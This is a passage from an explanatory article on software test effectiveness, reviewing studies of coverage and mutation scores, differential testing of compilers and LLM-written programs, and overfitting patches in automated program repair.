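R² is the share of the variation in mutation scores that a straight line through the data accounts for. Statement coverage predicted mutation scores best, with a fitted line that put a project's mutation score at about 0.87 times its statement coverage. Gopinath and colleagues forced the line through zero, and the usual formula for R² gives higher values for such lines, so τ is the safer measure. Once they knew a project's statement coverage, the size of its test suite did not significantly improve the prediction.

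They offer a partial explanation for why statement coverage did well. Suppose one branch of a decision contains one statement and the other contains three. A test of either branch gives 50% branch coverage, but the longer branch has more places for mutants. The number of mutants in a project was almost proportional to its number of statements, so if tests killed every mutant they reached, the mutation score would equal statement coverage. Their result therefore depends on how mutation tools work. If real faults cluster in complicated conditions, for example, statement coverage could predict them less well.

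The two studies answer different questions, so their findings are compatible. Gopinath and colleagues wanted to help a developer who has one suite and must decide whether the program needs more testing. Across hundreds of projects, some tests run almost none of the code and others run nearly all of it, so the projects are easy to tell apart by coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program. If 1,000 random suites of 100 tests all cover between 40% and 45% of a program, other differences between the suites can easily matter more than the small differences in coverage.

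Even across projects, coverage ranks test suites less reliably once it is high. Among the 41 projects whose own tests covered at least 80% of statements, τ fell from 0.82 to 0.46, meaning that coverage ordered about 73% of pairs correctly instead of 91%.

### Real bugs, with size left free

Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, used real bugs instead of mutants, 67 from the web library HTTPClient and 92 from the JavaScript engine Rhino. For each bug, they ran Randoop for five minutes on the repaired version of the program, which produced about 4,000 tests on average. They then drew random suites containing 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the tests. A suite detected the bug if it passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

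| Correlation with detecting the bug | HTTPClient | Rhino |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Statement coverage | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Branch coverage | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Coverage therefore correlates with finding real bugs as well as with killing mutants. But Kochhar and colleagues varied coverage by varying the number of tests, from about 7 to about 4,000, and did not compare suites of equal size. Their results are consistent with coverage mattering, but also with only the number of tests mattering. The higher correlation for coverage in Rhino does not settle this, because these correlations measure how well a straight line fits, and going from 7 tests to 400 probably helps far more than going from 3,600 to 4,000.

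### Assertions

The number of tests also doesn't measure what the tests check. Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java projects with a total of 5,892 tests and 24,701 assertions. In one experiment, they kept every test in a project's suite but only a random subset of the assertions. Each project's suites therefore had the same number of tests, but the number of assertions still correlated with the mutation score at 0.93 to 0.98.

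A high correlation is unsurprising here, because all the suites for a project drew on the same assertions, and adding more of them can only kill more mutants. This doesn't mean that a team whose tests contain more assertions has better tests than a team with fewer. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores. The correlation experiment does show that suites with equal numbers of tests can differ greatly in effectiveness, so matching suites by number of tests is a loose control.

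Zhang and Mesbah also removed all the assertions from each suite to see which mutants still died by crashing. Assertions accounted for 73% of the kills in one project and 28% in another. A mutation score can therefore be high largely because many mutants crash. Such a score makes a verifier look stricter than it is if the wrong programs it receives return wrong answers without crashing.

They found a similar pattern for coverage when they compared suites with equal assertion coverage, the share of statements that contribute to a value some assertion checks. Statement coverage still correlated with the full mutation score, with a τ of 0.50 to 0.76. When they counted only the kills that needed an assertion, τ ranged from 0.01 to 0.63, so running more code without checking more results mostly catches crashes.

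### Mutation scores and 299 real faults

Just and colleagues reported that mutation scores correlate with the detection of real faults independently of coverage, but they did not control for suite size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for it in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 faults from the Java database Defects4J and 68 from CoREBench, a collection of faults in four C programs. They left out another 126 Defects4J faults because a single suite took over an hour to run.

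For each fault, the researchers pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones. They drew 10,000 suites of random sizes, up to 20% of the pool, and then 10,000 suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50%. For every suite, they recorded the mutation score and whether any test detected the fault.

When suite sizes varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. At fixed sizes, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that the strong correlations in earlier work came largely from suite size. Their regressions complicate this a little, because size and mutation score together predicted detection better than either did alone.

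They then asked what a tester would gain by choosing the highest-scoring suites. At each size, they compared the top-scoring suites with all suites of that size:

| | Defects4J | CoREBench |
|---|---|---|
| Faults with a significant gain for the top 10% | 138 of 231 | 59 of 68 |
| Average gain in detection, top 25% of suites | 8 points | 18 points |
| Average gain in detection, top 10% of suites | 11 points | 46 points |

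The average gains cover only faults where the improvement was statistically significant. Even so, a gain of 46 percentage points is large for a score thought to be only weakly related to fault detection. Papadakis and colleagues infer that a correlation over all suites can miss an improvement that appears mainly at the highest scores. They recommend using mutants to guide test improvement, but not to replace real faults in experiments.

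They trace the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. They rated each mutant's similarity to a fault from 0 to 1 by comparing which tests detect each. For half of the faults, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. A suite can therefore kill thousands of mutants unrelated to the fault without killing the few that resemble it.

Controlling for suite size has since become common advice, and researchers still follow it. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), for example, calls the mutation score a contested proxy and reports mutants killed per test when comparing suites of very different sizes.

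### Objections to fixing the size

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that this advice is wrong. Its eight authors include Gopinath, Holmes and René Just, whose earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions.

They first object that the experiments do not represent how developers work, since developers do not set out to write exactly 100 tests or pick tests at random from a pool. The number of tests is also arbitrary, because a programmer can merge ten tests into one or split one into ten without changing what they check. The blog post on mutation scores adds that copying every test doubles the size of a suite without improving it.

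A deeper problem is that a criterion may improve a suite partly by making it larger. In the shipping example, the surviving boundary mutants led to two more tests, which made the suite both larger and better. Comparing only suites of equal size would leave this improvement out. Size may inflate both the score and fault detection, or it may be a step between them. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the correlation would fall in either case when size is fixed.

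Chen and colleagues also have a statistical objection. Whether a suite detects a particular fault is a yes-or-no matter, and correlations with such a variable are small when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, take 1,000 suites of equal size, half with high mutation scores and half with low ones, and suppose that every high-scoring suite detects the fault. The only suites that miss it are low-scoring. Larger suites miss it less often:

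| Suite size | High-scoring suites that detect the fault | Low-scoring suites that detect it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 500 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.58 |
| Large | 500 of 500 | 480 of 500 | 0.14 |

In every row, all the suites that miss the fault are in the low-scoring half. Yet a researcher who looked only at large suites would report a correlation of 0.14 and call it weak. In one sense that is fair, because a tester with a large suite has little left to gain. But if the fault represents a kind of wrong program that a verifier must not accept, the 20 failures are the cases that matter, and the score can be used to tell which half they are in.

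For scores that follow a bell curve, Chen and colleagues give the highest possible correlation. If a proportion p of suites detects the fault, it is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

The proportion p depends on the pool. If K of the N tests in the pool detect the fault, a random suite of n tests includes at least one of them with probability

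p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One Defects4J fault, Closure-100, has a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect it. A suite with 10% of the pool leaves out any given test with probability 0.9, so it leaves out all 23 with probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%. Then p is 0.91 and the correlation can be at most about 0.56.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed four of the faults in detail. The middle columns give the correlation between mutation score and detection for suites of a fixed size, as a percentage of the pool, and the last column gives it for suites of varying size:

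| Fault | Detecting tests in the pool | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Sizes from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The zeros for Chart-24 and Math-6 are not evidence for or against mutants, because practically every suite of these sizes detected the fault. For Lang-51, fixing the size made the correlation stronger, which should not happen if size explains the relation. Lang-51 also shows that the maximum is only approximate. At 10% of the pool, p is 0.1 and the formula gives a maximum of 0.58, but the observed correlation is 0.62, so the scores did not follow a bell curve.

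This lopsidedness was common. At 11 of the 20 sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%. It may also explain some of the 93 Defects4J faults for which the top-scoring suites brought no significant gain, since detection can't rise significantly for a fault that nearly every suite already detects. A typical correlation of 0.05 to 0.20 is therefore poor evidence that mutation scores are uninformative, though it doesn't show that they are informative. Chen and colleagues ran a different experiment to test that.

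### Coverage, mutants and random choice

They used the same 231 faults, but only the developers' tests. For each fault, they built suites by trying tests in random order and keeping a test only if it met a new goal, either covering new code or killing a new mutant. They stopped when no goals were left and repeated this 100 times per fault. At every step, they compared the suite with a random one of the same size. The selection process therefore determined suite size, which didn't have to be fixed in advance.

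Until coverage was complete, choosing tests by coverage found faults at least as often as choosing the same number of tests by the mutants they killed, and both did better than random choice. Coverage likely did well partly because almost any early test kills some new mutant, so requiring a new kill excludes few tests, whereas requiring new coverage excludes tests that only run code already covered.

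Suites reach complete coverage much sooner than they kill every killable mutant, however. Suites that killed every killable mutant found more faults than suites with complete coverage, but they were also much larger. To separate the effect of size from that of the criterion, Chen and colleagues extended suites that had complete coverage, either by starting again with coverage and combining the resulting suites or by switching to mutants. Switching to mutants gave the highest fault detection rate at every size, which supports Google's practice of mutating only covered lines.

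They also started with suites that detected a fault and removed tests while keeping either coverage or the mutation score complete. Most of the suites that kept a complete mutation score still detected the fault, while those that kept complete coverage lost much of their ability to detect it.

These results may not predict how well suites detect unknown faults, because every Defects4J fault comes with a test that exposes it. The experiment measures how often a method picks such a test from a pool that already contains one, but a tester who has not yet found the bug may have no such test.

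### Probabilistic coupling

Running thousands of selections is expensive, so Chen and colleagues propose a shortcut. Just and colleagues had counted a fault as either coupled to a mutant or not. Probabilistic coupling makes this a matter of degree. For a fault f and a goal g, such as killing a certain mutant or covering a certain branch, it is

P(a test detects f | the test meets g),

which they estimate as the share of tests meeting g that also detect f. They then take the highest value over all the goals, because most goals have nothing to do with any given fault.

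The shipping function, which charges 5 for delivery on totals below 50, can serve as an example. Suppose the pool has five tests, with totals of 60, 50, 49, 30 and 20, and the goals come from the correct function. (Chen and colleagues took theirs from the faulty code.)

| Fault | Test that detects it | Closest branch goal | Closest mutant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery only above 50 | 50 | Condition true: tests 60 and 50, so 1/2 | "More than 50": test 50, so 1 |
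| Free delivery on a total of 30 | 30 | Condition false: tests 49, 30 and 20, so 1/3 | "Always true": tests 49, 30 and 20, so 1/3 |

A suite that kills every mutant must include the test with a total of 50, so it always detects the boundary fault. A suite with full branch coverage may use 60 instead, so it detects the fault half the time. Mutants are no better than branches for the fault at 30, because any of three tests satisfies either criterion and only one of them detects the fault.

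In this example, the highest coupling equals the chance that the selection procedure of Chen and colleagues will pick a test that detects the fault. In general it only approximates that chance, because it ignores that a test chosen for one goal may happen to detect a fault related to another. For both coverage and mutation, the highest couplings on the 231 faults were distributed similarly to the detection rates from the full simulations.

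The calculation requires a known fault and a pool of tests, some of which detect it. A developer preparing a verifier could use incorrect programs written by a model as the faults, and learn whether choosing tests that kill mutants tends to yield tests that reject those programs. But running a finished suite on the programs is a simpler way to measure how often it accepts them.

### What the evidence on each side supports

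The two sides agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Papadakis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied the same 231 Java faults, and both found that suites chosen to kill mutants detect more faults than random suites of the same size. Chen and colleagues reject the inference that a small correlation at a fixed size means a weak relation between score and fault detection. Their argument is convincing for faults that nearly every suite detects or nearly every suite misses. The finding about irrelevant mutants still stands, however, and it is a good reason to doubt small differences between scores.

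The case against coverage is narrower than the title of Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper suggests. Coverage is an unreliable guide to how many mutants a suite will kill when the comparison is among random suites of equal size for one program. The data from Gopinath and colleagues supports using coverage to recognise a badly tested program, and the selection experiment supports using coverage first and mutants afterwards. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found a similar contrast between comparing groups and comparing suites within a group. At a fixed size, mutation scores distinguished different models' tests fairly well but were little help in comparing suites from the same model.

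Whether suite size matters to a developer preparing a reward depends on the decision. If the developer is choosing between keeping a suite as it is and adding tests that kill its surviving mutants, it makes no difference whether the improvement comes from better tests or just more of them, provided the tests are correct and quick enough to run. If a generator has produced 20 tests for each of 10,000 tasks and the developer wants to discard the weakest suites, the suites are all the same size, so the doubts about ranking by score apply in full.

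The studies of real faults take one fault and check which of many suites detect it, whereas a verifier is one suite run against many wrong programs. Even a perfect ranking of suites would not determine the false acceptance rate. If the best of ten suites rejects 20% of a model's wrong programs and the worst rejects 2%, a score could rank all ten correctly, and the best suite would still accept 80% of the wrong programs.

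## Compilers and independently written programs: testing by comparison

Working out the expected result of each new test by hand is slow. Differential testing avoids this work by using a second program as the oracle.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers by comparison. A generator wrote a random C program, several compilers translated it into machine code, and the testers compared the outputs of the translated programs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that had translated that program might have a bug. Nobody had to know the correct output in advance, so computers could run millions of tests while people looked only at the few that produced a difference.

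A random program of 500 to 600 lines is hard to investigate, so another tool shortened it. The tool removed a statement or simplified a constant, kept the change if the difference remained, and tried again. This could take 10,000 or more compilations, but it typically left only a few lines.

Differential testing requires a second implementation and inputs that have only one correct result. Many C programs have no single correct result. Division by zero, for example, is undefined in C, so two correct compilers can produce code that behaves differently. When a program produced a difference, DIGITAL's testers generated it again with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded it if it broke the rules of C. The inputs must also reach the compiler's later stages. Random characters rarely get past the first stage, so the testers wrote generators at seven levels of quality, from random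 characters up to valid programs that resemble real ones.

Comparing compilers misses an error that all of them make, and if most of them make the same error, the correct compiler looks faulty. McKeeman proposes rating competing compilers by how often each disagrees with the majority in a million tests, and adds that the developers of a low-rated compiler can either fix it or prove the majority wrong.

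### Csmith: hundreds of bugs, little new coverage

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates only C programs with a single meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour for which a compiler may choose among several options. A Csmith program must avoid all of these or give the same output whichever option the compiler chooses.

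Csmith writes a program piece by piece, choosing each construct at random from a grammar. Before keeping a piece, it works out which variables the piece may read or change and where each pointer may point. In p + func(), for instance, if the function might change p, the result could depend on whether the compiled program reads p before or after the call, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow and keeps array indexes within bounds. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, so testers need to compare only one number.

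Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release.

The researchers expected these programs to run large parts of the compilers that the existing test suites had missed. To check, they measured coverage with each compiler's own tests, and again after adding 10,000 Csmith programs:

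| Coverage | GCC, own tests | GCC, with Csmith | LLVM, own tests | LLVM, with Csmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 75.13% | 75.58% | 74.54% | 74.69% |
| Functions | 82.23% | 82.41% | 72.90% | 72.95% |
| Branches | 46.26% | 47.11% | 59.22% | 59.48% |

No coverage measure rose by even one percentage point. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the old tests already ran the buggy code, and some of the bugs may be in the 4,471 newly covered branches of GCC. But the most common cause of the bugs was a faulty safety check, which can work for some values and fail for others.

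In one LLVM bug, the compiler simplified "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b", which is valid only if a is less than b. LLVM did check this, but it compared the constants as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293. With a = 0 and b = −3, the check passed when it should have failed, and the compiled program gave the wrong answer for x = 0. A test with a = 5 and b = 10 runs the same check and gets the right answer. If earlier tests already made the check both pass and fail, a test with a = 0 and b = −3 exposes the bug without adding line or branch coverage.

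A failure to raise coverage is therefore poor evidence that new tests are worthless. The study of Java faults by Just and colleagues also supports this, since more than half of its triggering tests ran no new statements. For GCC, coverage showed which quarter of the lines no test ran, but not which of the remaining lines were well tested.

### Ranking fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

Csmith is a specialised fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes and memory errors. Researchers often rank fuzzers by coverage because many runs find no bugs.

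Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. They sorted 341,595 bug reports into 235 distinct bugs. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, which they define as a correlation of at least 0.9. But when they ranked the fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours.

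Both results can hold at once. Suppose that after an hour, fuzzer A has covered 1,000 branches and found 2 bugs, while fuzzer B has covered 1,100 branches and found 1 bug. After a day, A has covered 2,000 branches and found 6 bugs, while B has covered 2,100 branches and found 5. Coverage and bugs found have a correlation of 0.94 across these four measurements, but at both times B has higher coverage and A has found more bugs.

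In a later study, *In Bugs We Trust*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues suspected that the bug counts were unreliable, because bugs are much rarer than branches. They split the programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and repeated this for many splits. On the 2022 data, rankings by coverage agreed strongly between the halves, while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly. Coverage on one half also predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts on the first half did. On Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted it equally well. The correlation of 0.49 therefore partly reflects noise in the bug counts, and does not show that coverage is a bad way to choose a fuzzer.

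These comparisons still concern only bugs that cause a crash or a memory error. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) measured how much fuzzers miss when they look only for such bugs. The researchers made 141,278 mutants of seven programs and ran four fuzzers on them. The best, AFL++, ran the mutated code in 30.9% of the mutants but detected only 8.8% of all mutants. Adding a tool that detects memory errors raised this to 9.1%. The researchers examined undetected mutants by hand and judged that looking for crashes could have caught few of them, although most behaved differently from the original program. Comparing their outputs with the original program's could expose many of these mutants without any increase in coverage.

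### Whether separately written programs make different mistakes

Agreement between two programs is good evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake. Engineers had relied on this assumption in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

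Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

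The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If two versions each fail on 0.1% of inputs, and do so independently, both fail on only one input in a million. For N versions with failure probabilities p₁ to p_N, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ [pᵢ ∏_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ)],

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that no version fails and that exactly one does. The blog post Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127 in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

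Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

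The experiment covers one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, most of them written by students with little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. For differential testing, the more important limitation is that two versions can fail on the same input with different wrong results, which a comparison would still detect. The figure of 1,255 is therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where failing versions agreed on a wrong result.

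Compilers seem to behave differently. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They think this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of a program, and these representations differ widely. They would have missed an error common to all the compilers, but if such errors were frequent, some should have appeared in two compilers and not in a third. How far to trust agreement therefore depends on the kind of program, and one cannot apply a figure for compilers to geometry programs.

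### Programs written by language models

Language models make second implementations easy to produce, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

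| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but they still failed together far more often than chance would explain. Using different programming languages helped little. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

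The main fault was in a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 contains them all. A few other failures occurred because the specification is ambiguous about angles very close to a limit, so it is debatable whether those programs were wrong.

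Ron and colleagues also applied voting to every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

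Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) cover many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 2 of 10 tests, the expected overlap is 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 tests, and the chance they fail the same two is 1 in 45.

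Significantly more failures were shared than chance would explain in 65.9% of the pairs on ordinary inputs, and in 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder for every program, and the calculation ignores differences in difficulty within each group of tests. Agreement is still no safer to rely on, since comparing programs is most useful on hard inputs. But many of the shared failures occurred because programs ran out of time, and comparison against a faster program would expose those.

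Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mix of models, and 24% when they came from a single model. Among the models tested, which did not include the largest, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. A developer who needs a second program should therefore take it from a different model or, better, use a solution that people have checked, as many programming benchmarks do.

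### What follows from a run without disagreements

Suppose two programs disagree on a share d of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n inputs without a disagreement, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate d. For 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.03%. If the programs disagreed more often than that, fewer than 5% of runs of 10,000 inputs would finish without a disagreement.

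The acceptance test in the 1986 experiment had 200 inputs, which gives a bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. Every version failed less often than that. The worst, which failed on 0.97% of inputs, had about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The bound shrinks slowly, so showing that a rate is below one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also argue that running several versions does not solve the problem, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

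The program under test can also be wrong on inputs where the two programs agree. If they disagree on at most a share d of the inputs and give the same wrong result on a share s, the program under test is wrong on at most d + s of the inputs. Running more tests that find no disagreement does not reduce s, which is zero only if the second program is correct wherever the two agree.

Even with a perfect reference, the bound applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. Suppose the shipping function gives free delivery only above 50 instead of from 50 upwards, so it is wrong only at 50. If a tester draws 10,000 whole-number order totals uniformly at random from 0 to 999,999, there is a 99% chance that the run will find no error. The bound of 0.03% is correct for those totals, since the program is wrong on only one in a million. But customers often add items to a basket to qualify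 for free delivery, so perhaps 5% of real orders come to exactly 50, and the program would overcharge all of them. Drawing totals from 0 to 99 instead would almost certainly expose the error within 1,000 tests.

In Csmith's longest clean run, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with machine-checked proofs for most of its translation steps, and found no wrong translations in its early 2011 version. This result has the same limitation, because Csmith could not then generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the run gives no bound on wrong translations of programs that use them.

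The inputs must also be different from those used to develop the program. If a programmer or a training process keeps changing a program until it passes 10,000 fixed inputs, the final run on those inputs will show no failures, however often the program fails on others.

The same formula gives the false acceptance rate of a suite used as a verifier. If the reference is correct, a program that is wrong on a share q of inputs passes on all n random inputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The false acceptance rate a is the average of this probability over the wrong programs that the policy writes. Suppose half of them are wrong on 10% of inputs and the other half on 0.01%. With 1,000 inputs, the suite rejects practically all of the first half and accepts about 90% of the second, so a is about 45%. With 10,000 inputs, a is still about 18%.

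## Automated program repair: test suites as the target of a search

The calculation at the end of the previous section assumes that a candidate's errors are independent of the tests. Automated program repair breaks this assumption. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, and keeps changing the program until every test passes. Its only objective is to pass the suite, whereas a human programmer runs the tests to check a fix based on some idea of what the program is for.

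Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every test. They say that a plausible but wrong patch "overfits" the tests, which is the same thing as a false acceptance.

### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, uses genetic programming, a kind of search loosely modelled on evolution. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it works:

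1. GenProg runs the tests to find the statements that failing tests execute, because the fault is probably among them.
2. It makes a population of variants by editing those places at random. It can delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the same program, but it cannot write anything new.
3. It runs the tests on each variant and computes a score, a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects variants at random, favouring those with higher scores, then recombines their edits and mutates them again.
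5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a variant passes every test or time runs out.

These mutations resemble the ones in mutation testing but have the opposite purpose. In mutation testing, a surviving mutant reveals a gap in the suite, whereas GenProg starts from a faulty program and returns a variant that passes every test as the repair.

Suppose the shipping function mistakenly checks for "more than 50" instead of "at least 50", and the suite contains only f(60) = 0 and f(50) = 0. A repair tool could make both tests pass by making the condition always true, but the shop would then deliver every order free. The patched program is the same as one of the eight mutants in the first section, which f(20) = 5 killed. A developer who had added that test to kill the mutant would also have blocked this patch.

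The score gives the search little guidance. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that most of the bugs in GenProg's main benchmark have only one failing test. For these bugs, the unrepaired program scores one test below a perfect patch, so there are no intermediate scores to show progress. RSRepair, a similar tool that chooses edits at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

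When a repair tool searches until a candidate passes the test suite, a large share of the patches it finds can be wrong even if the suite accepts few wrong candidates. If candidates are independent, the first section's formula for the wrong share of accepted programs also gives the chance that the first candidate to pass is wrong. If one candidate in 100,000 is correct and one wrong candidate in 1,000 passes, about 99% of successful searches end with a wrong patch. For half of the patches to be correct, the suite would have to accept only one in 100,000 wrong candidates. If the tool cannot produce a correct patch, every patch it finds is wrong, and searching longer only makes it more likely to find a wrong patch.

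### Patches that remove features

Earlier papers had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi and colleagues checked its published patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They also built a tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement or block.

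| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Bugs repaired, according to earlier papers | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Bugs with a patch that really passes the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 414 patches published for GenProg, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test in the suite that had accepted them. Another 105 passed the tests but were wrong, and only 5 were correct. (The benchmark is also flawed, because 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to features.)

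GenProg accepted the 304 patches because the checks were too weak. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, without checking the image it produced. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg's test program ran it on the patched version of the language. If a patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and the test program could record the crash as a success. Of the 167 patches GenProg accepted for PHP, 138 did not pass all the tests.

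Coverage could not have revealed these weak checks, because it doesn't depend on the oracle. A mutation score computed with the same scripts might have revealed them, since mutants that only corrupted libtiff's images would have survived.

The other 105 wrong patches passed because the tests lacked inputs that would have exposed them. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or returning early from a function. Qi and colleagues found that often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made every test pass. In libtiff, for example, a check against integer overflow sometimes triggered when it should not have. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

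Qi and colleagues then repaired the weak checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found no patches.

The better tests stopped the false acceptances but did not lead GenProg to correct patches. One likely reason is that it could produce very few. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of these patches were also in GenProg's search space. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary improvement to a suite would help, because the researchers designed the new tests to reject specific patches.

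### Separate tests for repair and evaluation

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by hand. Smith and colleagues instead used one test suite to guide the repair and another to evaluate the result, so they could measure overfitting on hundreds of programs.

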